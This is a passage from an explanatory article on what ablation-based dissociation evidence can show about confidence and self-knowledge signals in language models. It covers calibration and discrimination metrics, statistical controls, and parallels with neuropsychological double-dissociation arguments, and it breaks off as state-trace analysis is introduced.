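# What dissociation evidence can and cannot show about self-knowledge circuits in neural networks

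## The claim and the concepts it uses

Dissociation evidence is a finding that damage to part of a system impairs one ability but spares another. Neuropsychologists have used it for about seventy years to infer the structure of the mind from the effects of brain injury. Researchers now produce the same pattern in artificial neural networks by switching off a small part of a network, then measuring what changes. Some of this work concerns self-knowledge, which here means a network's information about whether its own answer is, or will be, correct. This definition does not imply consciousness.

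In a hypothetical example of dissociation evidence, a language model answers 1,000 trivia questions, gets 70% right, and gives a confidence level for each answer. Its calibration error is 0.05, meaning that its confidence differs by an average of five percentage points from the share of answers that are correct. A researcher then switches off one internal feature and asks the same questions again. Accuracy falls to 69%, while calibration error quadruples to 0.20.

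Real results come close to this. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which presents a method for improving both accuracy and calibration, cites earlier work on "entropy neurons" that regulate a model's confidence without affecting its task performance. But the single feature is a simplification. In CORAL's ablation experiments, individual features had negligible effects on the network's signals of correctness.

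### What "separate" can mean

People want to conclude that the network has a separate mechanism for knowing what it knows. How strong that claim is depends on what "separate" means.

The weakest reading of the claim is that the network has *separate parts*, meaning that some component affects confidence but not answers. A radio's volume knob is a separate part in this sense. It changes how loudly a station plays but not which station plays, and this doesn't show that the radio receives one broadcast for the music and another for the loudness.

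The stronger claim that the network has *separate signals* means that its confidence depends on some information that played no part in selecting the answer. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" because that name scored highest among the candidates. If its confidence depends only on that score, there is one signal. If its confidence also depends on how often Canberra appeared in the training data, and that frequency played no part in choosing Canberra over Sydney, there are two.

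The strongest claim is that the network has a *dedicated mechanism*, a component used only for self-assessment. Information about how often a place appeared in training might affect the model's confidence and also make its prose more cautious or its answers longer. A component that carried this information would supply a separate signal without being dedicated to self-assessment. The term "self-knowledge circuit" suggests a dedicated mechanism, but the numbers in the invented example relate most directly to the claim of separate parts.

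### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of the question can include information from earlier tokens. Simple units called neurons then transform the vector at each position. Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The model's activations are the values that all these quantities take while it processes a particular question.

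After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have logits of 5, 4 and 1 and every other token has a far lower logit, the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The model then picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs again until the answer is complete.

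### Features and ablation

Before switching off part of a network, a researcher has to decide what counts as a part. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input (Sharkey, Batson et al., *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). A common explanation is superposition, which lets a network represent more properties than its vectors have dimensions, provided that only a few of those properties are present at once. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the network gives each property its own direction in the space of activations, but there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so they overlap. As a result, activating the direction for one property also activates others to a lesser extent (*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, 2026).

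A feature, in the sense used from here on, is such a direction, which researchers take to stand for one property. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. It has two layers. The encoder reads an activation vector $x$ and assigns a strength $f_i(x)$ to each entry in a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, and the decoder adds the directions back up:

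$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The term $b$ is a constant offset. Training makes the sum match $x$ as closely as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero, so that only a few features account for any one activation. The researcher then works out what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the inputs on which it is strong. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's layers are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Experimenters ablate both neurons and features.

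Ablation means removing a component's contribution. For a feature, the experimenter subtracts its share from the activation vector and lets the rest of the network run as usual:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

This sets the feature to zero. Mean ablation instead sets it to $\bar f_i$, its average strength over many inputs, which gives $x' = x - (f_i(x) - \bar f_i)\, d_i$. The feature still contributes its usual amount but no longer carries information about the question at hand. Both are hard interventions in the sense used in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023). The experimenter replaces the rule that computes some variable with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged.

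An ablation can target more than a single feature. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ablated the whole residual-stream vector at a chosen token and layer, replacing it with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. An ablation can also be partial. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports scaling 20 features specific to prompts that call for a statement of possibility to 75%, 50%, 25% and finally 0% of their normal strength, on prompts that the model had handled correctly. The share it still handled correctly fell to 69%, 39%, 16% and 0%, and with the features at zero the model switched to unhedged assertions on all 206 prompts. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen features left performance flat. Without that control, the collapse might only show that the model cannot tolerate damage of that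 size.

### Where confidence can be read

A calibration error is a property of a particular measure of confidence, and a language model has three main sources of such measures.

The first is the model's output probabilities. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.72, 0.72 can serve as its confidence. For answers of several tokens, researchers use the probability of the whole sequence or a version adjusted for length. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) calls all of these token confidence. For a related measure, sampling agreement, researchers have the model answer the same question several times with some randomness and measure how much the answers agree.

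A researcher can also look inside, with a probe. This is a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer and predicts whether the answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual linear form:

$$p(z = 1 \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector, $z = 1$ means that the answer is correct, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ on questions whose answers have already been marked, then tests the probe on other questions. The activations can come from before or after the model answers. Because the probe is not part of the network, a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations but not that the network uses it.

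Finally, the model can state its confidence when a prompt asks for a percentage or a label such as "almost certain", which is called verbalised confidence. The model generates the token "80" from logits, just as it generated "Canberra", so the probability of the token "80" is distinct from the confidence that the token expresses.

These measures are not interchangeable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports correlations of 0.32 to 0.43 between verbalised confidence and a calibrated form of token confidence, and each helped predict when a model would decline to answer. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared verbalised confidence, probes and sampling agreement in five Qwen2.5 models. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would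 disagree, not whether an answer was correct. Probes and sampling agreement matched moderately well in most tests, but verbalised confidence had almost no correlation with either. Verbalised confidence also depended on how it was elicited. The experimenters asked for a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, or a decision to answer or pass, and the rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. This was partly a ceiling effect, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher.

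So to interpret the invented result, we need to know whether the rise from 0.05 to 0.20 is in token confidence or verbalised confidence. If it is in token confidence, the ablation has changed the distribution from which the model picks its answers, whereas a rise in verbalised confidence may mean that only the later report has changed.

### Single and double dissociation

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the vocabulary for such results in 1955. According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), Teuber began from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight, and there are two ways to ask whether this ability is special to that region. The localisation question is whether the ability depends on the temporal lobes alone or on other areas as well. The dedication question is whether the temporal lobes serve only this ability. Likewise,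 to claim that a network component is a dedicated mechanism is to claim that it serves only one ability.

A patient whose temporal-lobe injury impairs discrimination by sight but not by touch shows a single dissociation. Teuber required a double dissociation to include a second patient, with damage elsewhere in the brain, who shows the reverse. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the components of the mind more than where they are located in the brain, later kept the requirement that the patients show opposite patterns of impairment but dropped the requirement that their damage be in different places.

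The standard clinical example comes from reading aloud. English has regular words such as "mint", which follow the usual pronunciation rules, and irregular ones such as "pint", which do not. Psychologists also test people on invented words such as "slint", which a reader can pronounce only by applying the rules. Surface dyslexia impairs the reading of irregular words. *Surface dyslexia*, by Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues, describes two patients with the disorder, in which a reader may follow the rules and pronounce "broad" as "brode" and "steak" as "steek". In phonological dyslexia, readers have trouble with invented words instead. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes an extreme case of each disorder. Patient KT, with surface dyslexia, read every regular and invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB, with phonological dyslexia, read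 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones.

Many psychologists explain the two cases by supposing that a skilled reader has two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters to sounds by rule. Damage to the look-up route would produce KT's errors, and damage to the rule route would produce WB's.

The hypothetical ablation result is a single dissociation because the ablation impairs confidence but spares answering. A double dissociation would also require a different ablation that lowered accuracy from 70% to, say, 50% but left the calibration error at 0.05, because the model's confidence fell in step with its accuracy. Neuropsychologists came to ask for both results because a single dissociation may only reflect that one task is more demanding than the other.

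### What lesion inference assumes

Davies lays out three assumptions that cognitive neuropsychologists rely on to infer the structure of a healthy mind from a patient's errors. How an ablated network compares with a damaged brain is different for each assumption.

Modularity is the assumption that the normal system consists of somewhat independent components. A trained network may not have such components, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, attention heads or layers.

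Subtractivity is the assumption that damage can remove or impair components but cannot add new ones or extensively reorganise the rest. This assumption is clearly safer for a network than for a patient, who may have had months to relearn. An ablation removes exactly what the experimenter specifies and leaves every weight unchanged, and the experimenter can reverse it and repeat it on the same questions. Geiger and colleagues write more generally that researchers can measure and manipulate the small parts of a network "with perfect precision and accuracy".

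Universality means that all healthy people share the same basic architecture. Without it, KT and WB could not count as evidence about the same reading system, because each was tested with only one of the two injuries. An experimenter can perform every ablation on a single network, and so needs universality only to extend a conclusion to other models. Interpretability researchers often want to do this, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list the universality of features and circuits across models among the field's main assumptions.

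### First-order and second-order confidence

The difference between one signal and two has a precise form in the psychology of decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who judges whether something is moving left or right. The true direction $d$ is −1 for left or 1 for right. The person receives a noisy internal sample of it, $X_{act}$, and answers "right" if the sample is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the answer $a$ matches the truth, given a second internal quantity $X_{conf}$ and the answer itself:

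$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{conf}, a)$$

On a first-order account, $X_{conf}$ and $X_{act}$ are the same, so the person bases confidence directly on the signal that determined the answer. A sample of 0.05, with noise of standard deviation 1, leads to the answer "right" and a confidence of about 0.52. Confidence can never fall below 0.5 on this account, because any sample that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left".

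On a second-order account the two quantities are distinct, though usually correlated. Fleming and Daw illustrate this with an actor who makes the choice and a confidence-rater who watches the same stimulus and judges whether the choice was correct. The rater knows her own sample and the actor's choice but not the actor's sample. Suppose the actor says "right" and the rater's sample is −1. If both have noise of standard deviation 1 and their errors are independent, the probability that "right" is correct is only 0.12 given the rater's sample alone. Taking the actor's choice into account raises it to 0.42, so the rater still thinks the actor has probably made a mistake. Fleming and Daw propose that a single person evaluates his or her own choices by the same kind of inference, which is how someone can give an answer and at once sense that it was wrong. If the two samples are perfectly correlated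 and equally noisy, the second-order model reduces to the first-order model.

Kumaran and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. On a first-order account, a model's verbalised confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced its answer. On a second-order account, it reflects a further evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which draws on partly independent information.

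A second-order account therefore comes close to the claim of separate signals, and it does not require a dedicated mechanism. The two still differ, because Fleming and Daw leave open how $X_{conf}$ arises. It might travel along a parallel pathway, depend on the same neural activity at a later moment, or just be a noisy copy of $X_{act}$. A noisy copy would make the system second-order by their definition, but it would not count as a separate signal here because it contains no information about the answer that $X_{act}$ lacks.

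## What the scores and the statistics can produce by themselves

In the invented ablation result, accuracy falls by one point while calibration error rises from 0.05 to 0.20. A network can show both changes without losing any information about which of its answers are correct, because accuracy and calibration error depend on different properties of its output.

### How rescaling the logits mimics a dissociation

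Accuracy depends only on which option comes first. As long as the model gives its most probable answer, the size of that answer's lead makes no difference. Calibration depends on exactly that size. Its usual score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

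$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model answers a set of three-option questions, and its logits on each one are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function gives the top option a probability of 0.665. If 66.5% of the answers are correct, the ECE is zero. An ablation then doubles every logit, to 4, 2 and 0. The same option still comes first, so the answers don't change and 66.5% of them are still correct. But the top option's probability is now 0.867, which raises the ECE to about 0.20.

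Halving the logits would restore the original confidence exactly, so the ablation removed no knowledge about correctness. The missing component is a separate part, like the radio's volume knob, but that is not evidence that it carries a separate signal. Entropy neurons are a real example of this kind of scaling.

The scale of a network's logits drifts during ordinary training. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old five-layer one, but the deeper network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. The best repair was often temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen after training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this leaves accuracy unaffected. Since rescaling the logits can repair much of a network's calibration, it can also spoil calibration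 without changing accuracy.

Temperature scaling therefore gives a simple check on an ablation result. The researcher fits a new temperature to the ablated network on separate questions and measures the ECE again. If the ECE returns to 0.05, the ablation probably changed little except the scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fits temperatures in the same way for intact models.

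All this assumes the model gives its top option. If it instead samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, rescaling the logits changes accuracy too. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) had four language models answer 8,000 factual questions at seven sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures lowered accuracy in all four, but in three of them the information confidence carried about correctness hardly changed between 0.3 and 1.0. So changing one number, the temperature, can impair calibration without affecting accuracy, or lower accuracy while leaving confidence about as informative, depending on how the model picks its answers.

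### When calibration error misses a real loss

The ECE can also improve while self-knowledge disappears. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that always predicting the overall accuracy pushes the ECE toward zero. If an ablation made a model with 70% accuracy report 70% confidence on every question, its ECE would fall from 0.05 to 0, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

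Cacioli gives a similar example with two hypothetical models. Model A is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model A's ECE is zero and Model B's is 0.16, but only Model B's confidence identifies the errors.

The Brier score handles this case better. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and Model B scores 0.074 while Model A scores 0.09. But the Brier score depends on calibration, discrimination and accuracy together, so we can't tell from a change in the score alone what the ablation damaged.

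### Discrimination and the mix of questions

Discrimination is the more direct test of lost self-knowledge. Its usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model B scores 1 and Model A scores 0.5, which is chance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that most values for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

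AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so raising them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Recalibrating verbalised confidence removes most of its calibration error but does not improve its weak discrimination. A fall in AUROC after an ablation is therefore harder to attribute to a change of scale.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes AUROC as invariant to temperature scaling, but this is strictly true only with two answer options. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a counterexample with three. One question has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The model's confidence is 0.576 on the first question and 0.512 on the second. Dividing all the logits by 3 reverses the order, to 0.411 and 0.428. The paper argues that such swaps are very rare because two questions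 tie only at isolated temperatures. But two questions swap order whenever the tie lies anywhere between the old temperature and the new one, so the number of swaps has to be measured. An experimenter can rescale the intact model's logits to match the ablated model's average confidence and measure how much AUROC changes.

Verbalised confidence has a simpler version of the problem. If an ablation makes the model report "100" for nearly every answer, most pairs of right and wrong answers are tied and AUROC falls toward 0.5, even if the activations still differ between right and wrong answers.

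AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate this with a model that answers two questions ten times each. It gets nine answers right on the easy question and one right on the hard question, and its confidence is always 1 on the easy question and always 0 on the hard one. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because confidence never varies within a question. In their experiments with five reasoning models, four measures of token-level certainty were all better at ranking questions by difficulty than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

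The same effect appears in people. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, reanalysed data from 31 people who judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. They compared each person's scores at their most frequent contrast level with their scores over all levels. Task performance did not differ significantly, but mixing the levels raised AUROC by 0.034.

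An ablation can change which questions are hard for a model, even when the experiment uses the same questions before and after. Suppose half the questions are easy for the model and half are hard. It gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, for 70% overall, and its confidence is high on the easy half and low on the hard half. Its AUROC is 0.80. An ablation then changes the two accuracies to 80% and 58% but leaves every confidence value unchanged. Overall accuracy is now 69%, and AUROC falls to 0.63. Judging by these two scores, the model seems to have lost self-knowledge with almost no loss of accuracy, although the ablation changed only its answers.

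### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Even with a fixed mix of questions, AUROC tends to rise with accuracy. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, which comes from signal detection theory and applies to tasks with two possible answers.

Take the task of deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review produces an amount of internal evidence, $x$, and that the answer is "positive" when $x$ exceeds some criterion. Across many reviews, the evidence forms two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one for each kind of review. The distance between their centres is d′, the sensitivity of the judgement:

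$$d' = z(\mathrm{HR}) - z(\mathrm{FAR})$$

HR is the share of positive reviews judged positive, FAR is the share of negative reviews judged positive, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations. An HR of 84% and an FAR of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

An ideal observer bases confidence on the same evidence as the answer and loses none of it. The further $x$ lies from the criterion, the more confident the observer is. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that d′ and the criterion then determine how well confidence can separate correct answers from wrong ones. If the observer has no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.66. A d′ of 2 gives 84% and about 0.80, and these figures are higher only because the task is easier.

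Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model has a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ is about 1. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, here 0.5. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the observer judges confidence.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, Mistral judging whether sentences came from speech or writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek judging whether sentences were positive or negative.

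The correction is good but incomplete. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large sets of human data from perceptual tasks. Effect sizes are in standard deviations:

| Change in conditions | Effect on AUROC | Effect on M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| From the hardest to the easiest items | 2.29 | −0.18 |
| From lower to higher overall confidence | 0.51 | 0.27 |

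Bias toward one of the two answers had no significant effect on any measure, but that test had only ten participants. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrected for task performance, with an effect of −0.58. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, as the default, though it becomes unstable when d′ is below about 1.

The effect of overall confidence matters most for ablation studies, because an ablation that only makes a network more confident overall could still shift its M-ratio a little. An M-ratio above 1 does not establish that confidence has its own signal. Rahnev warns against that inference, and in the contrast experiment, mixing difficulty levels alone raised the ratio by 0.178. A fall in the M-ratio is also ambiguous. Fleming and Lau note that it could reflect noisier evidence or a shifting standard for what counts as "confident".

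The M-ratio also does not suit open-ended questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", because computing d′ requires a choice between two fixed answers. Researchers can treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but Cacioli shows that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps the ratio near 1. Cacioli instead divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness, which gives 0 when confidence is uninformative. On trivia questions, the four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on this measure, which ranked them in the same order as AUROC.

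### What "accuracy unchanged" requires

The claim that the ablation did not reduce accuracy rests on a null result. With 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.8 percentage points. If a difference isn't statistically significant, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one.

A paired comparison is more precise because both versions of the network answer the same questions, and only the answers whose correctness changes matter. If an ablation turns 30 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the net loss is one percentage point, with a 95% interval of ±1.4 points. If a second ablation turns 150 answers from right to wrong and 140 from wrong to right, the net loss is the same, but the interval is ±3.3 points. "Spared" would describe the second result poorly, because the correctness of 290 answers changed, even though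 the accuracy scores are the same for both ablations.

The researcher needs an equivalence test to support the claim that accuracy is unchanged. The researcher chooses in advance the largest change that would not matter, then shows that the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the change has to lie inside that margin. With 30 losses and 20 gains, the interval runs from −2.2 to +0.2 points, so the test passes with a margin of three points but fails with a margin of two.

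In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) used such a test to study whether language models can report changes that an experimenter makes to their activations. The models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, and the test bounded their advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points, which is much more informative than "no significant difference". Servajean and Servajean also set margins in advance, and they called a result inconclusive when its interval crossed a margin.

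The precision of AUROC depends on the number of errors as well as the number of questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) breaks down the results of 33 language models by subject area. Half of the groups contain 20 errors or fewer, and the median width of the interval for AUROC is 0.202. The invented experiment has about 300 errors, so its interval would be about 0.06 wide if AUROC were 0.80.

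None of this helps if the correctness labels are wrong. Cacioli's earlier versions reported that the least accurate of the four models had the most informative confidence and the most accurate had the least. But the automatic scorer often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56% and its confidence fell from the most informative to the third most informative. An ablation that makes answers longer could create the same kind of artefact within a single model, so researchers should check a sample of answers by hand from the runs with and without the ablation.

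### Testing the difference between the effects

A significant effect on confidence and a nonsignificant effect on accuracy do not establish a dissociation, because the two effects may be nearly the same size and fall on either side of the significance threshold. Researchers have to test whether the two effects differ from each other.

John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and colleagues developed an established method that neuropsychologists use to test for a dissociation in a single patient. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, sets out two criteria. The patient's score on one task must differ significantly from that of healthy controls, and the difference between the patient's two scores must be significantly larger than the differences among controls. Two people in the study scored normally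 on all the object tests and so seemed to show a dissociation, but the study still had to test the difference between their face and object scores. Overall, it concluded that problems with faces and objects go together. *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients* applies the same criteria, with 20 people as controls, to compare patients' memory with their ability to monitor it, which is closer to the question of self-knowledge.

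The test of the difference requires the controls' means, standard deviations and the correlation between their two scores, as *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes. With a large control group, it comes close to

$$D = \frac{z_X - z_Y}{\sqrt{2 - 2r}}$$

where $z_X$ and $z_Y$ are the patient's scores in standard deviations from the control means, and $r$ is the correlation.

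Networks have no healthy controls, so an experimenter can ablate several hundred random features and use the resulting changes as the control group. Suppose ablating the target feature lowers accuracy by 1.5 standard deviations more than the average random ablation does, and AUROC by 2.1 more. If only the lowest 5% counts as impaired, AUROC is impaired and accuracy is not. But if the two changes have a correlation of 0.6 across the random ablations, $D$ is only 0.67, and about half of those ablations would show a difference at least that large in either direction, so the target feature would fail the second criterion.

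### Picking one feature out of thousands

Researchers usually search through many features. A sparse autoencoder may have 16,000, and the natural procedure is to ablate each in turn and keep the one that most clearly affects confidence with little effect on accuracy. Even if no feature had any real effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 800. The largest chance effect would be about four standard deviations from the average, which would look like overwhelming evidence to a reader who did not know about the search.

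*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results with a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights. Several directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. They recommend repeating an analysis on a randomised network to see what results the method produces when the network has learned nothing.

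A randomised network is of limited use as a control for ablation, because it already performs at chance and has no above-chance accuracy to lose. Two other controls work better. The researcher can select the feature on one set of questions and measure its effect on another, which removes the advantage it gained by chance on the first set. The researcher can also compare the feature's effect on the new questions with that of random ablations in the same trained network. Ferrara points out that random changes of equal size may do unequal damage, and proposes matching them by their effect on the network's output. This is hard to do, and Ferrara achieved the match in one of eight models and overshot it in another.

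### The scores to report

A researcher who wants to claim that an ablation impaired self-knowledge and spared accuracy should report at least the following, with intervals from paired comparisons and on questions that played no part in choosing the feature:

1. Accuracy, the number of answers that changed in each direction, and the margin within which accuracy counts as unchanged.
2. ECE for each measure of confidence, before and after fitting a new temperature or other recalibration on separate questions.
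3. AUROC, the number of errors behind it, and its value within groups of questions of similar difficulty.
4. Average confidence and the share of replies at the top of the scale.
5. For two-choice tasks, d′, meta-d′ and the M-ratio. For open-ended questions, a measure of information such as Cacioli's.
6. The same scores for random ablations that do similar damage, a test of the difference between the two effects, and the number of features searched.

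## Arguments from task difficulty and from double dissociation

Suppose an ablation passes every check in that list. Accuracy falls from 72% to 71%, AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.68, and no random ablation of similar size has a comparable effect. The measurement is sound, but judging an answer may be harder for the network than producing it. In that case, if both tasks depend on the damaged component, light damage would impair confidence judgments first.

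### Lashley's mazes and Teuber's second patient

This objection is older than the term "double dissociation". In 1930 the psychologist Karl Lashley described how damage to the cortex affected habits that rats had learned. As Davies recounts, the rats lost the habit of telling bright from dim only after injury to the area striata, a visual area of the cortex. Damage to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever it was, impaired their performance in a complex maze, while their performance in a simpler maze survived damage of up to 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore impair performance in the complex maze but not in the simple one, but this is no reason to think that rats have a separate mechanism for complex mazes.

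Teuber suggested that any lesion large enough to cause symptoms may have two effects, a specific one that depends on its location and a general one that depends on its size. So when temporal lobe damage impairs sight but spares touch, both abilities may still depend on the temporal lobes, with sight more vulnerable. This explanation cannot account for Teuber's second patient, who had the reverse pattern. If touch were simply less vulnerable than sight, damage elsewhere would not impair touch and spare sight.

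In a network, random ablations of similar size estimate the general effect of damage. They don't rule out that answers and confidence both depend on the ablated component, but to different degrees.

### Resource artefacts

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice generalized this worry in 1988. His simplest case is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are more demanding, so nobody would propose a separate system for them. Shallice calls such an apparent dissociation a resource artefact.

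On this account, a component supplies some amount of a resource, $r$, and damage reduces that amount. Each task has a performance-resource curve, which gives the score for every value of $r$. The curve can have any shape as long as reducing $r$ never improves the score.

*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes how damage to a single resource can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Two patients differ only in how much of the resource they have lost, 25% or 70%. On one task, scores fall in proportion to the loss, so the patients score 75% and 30%. On the other, the curve is S-shaped: losses of up to 30% hardly matter, but performance then collapses, giving scores of, say, 98% and 10%. The patient with lighter damage does much better on the S-shaped task than on the proportional one, while the reverse is true of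 the patient with heavier damage.

But the patient with the heavier damage is worse at both tasks. Shallice's stricter pattern, a crossover, compares the patients with each other on each task. Patient P has to beat patient Q on one task, and Q has to beat P on the other. A single resource cannot produce this. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two curves and P does better on the first task, then

$$g_1(r_P) > g_1(r_Q) \;\Rightarrow\; r_P > r_Q \;\Rightarrow\; g_2(r_P) \ge g_2(r_Q)$$

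so Q cannot do better on the second task.

The usual clinical definition of a double dissociation requires two patients with opposite patterns, each normal on one task and impaired on the other. This is weaker than it sounds because all four scores could lie just either side of the cut-offs, and the differences between the patients could then be noise. Bates and colleagues also warn that unreliable tests correlate poorly with each other, which makes false dissociations more likely.

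For a network, a crossover takes two ablations. One of them has to leave accuracy higher, and AUROC lower, than the other does.

### Reversed association

The proof assumes that more of the resource never hurts either task. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. For example, turning a radio's tone dial one way strengthens the bass and weakens the treble. Two radios with their dials stuck at opposite ends would show a double dissociation between bass and treble, although each has only one dial controlling both.

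Dunn and Kirsner also objected that dissociation arguments assume selective influence, the idea that a variable can affect one process without affecting the others. They thought most psychologists would reject this idea. They proposed a different test, reversed association, which is any nonmonotonic relation between two scores. Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* defines it as a pattern in which the scores change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair, which may share a condition with the first. The tone dial can only move bass and treble in opposite directions, so if both also fall together in some condition, something else must have changed, such as the volume.

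Kadlec and van Rooij show that a reversed association rules out a single process behind both scores if each score only rises or only falls as that process increases. If either score can rise and then fall, a single process could still explain the result. If more of the process always improves both scores, the crossover alone rules out a single process.

Kadlec and van Rooij also correct Dunn and Kirsner's claim that only processes that vary independently can produce a reversed association. In their counterexample, the score on one task is $p_1 + p_2$, and the second process depends entirely on the first, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$. As $p_1$ goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the score goes from 0.16 to 0.25 and back to 0.16. If the score on the other task is just $p_1$, the two scores rise together and then move in opposite directions, even though $p_1$ alone determines both.

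### Plotting graded ablations

State-trace analysis, which the mathematical psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, turns this test into a graph. For a network the procedure is as follows:

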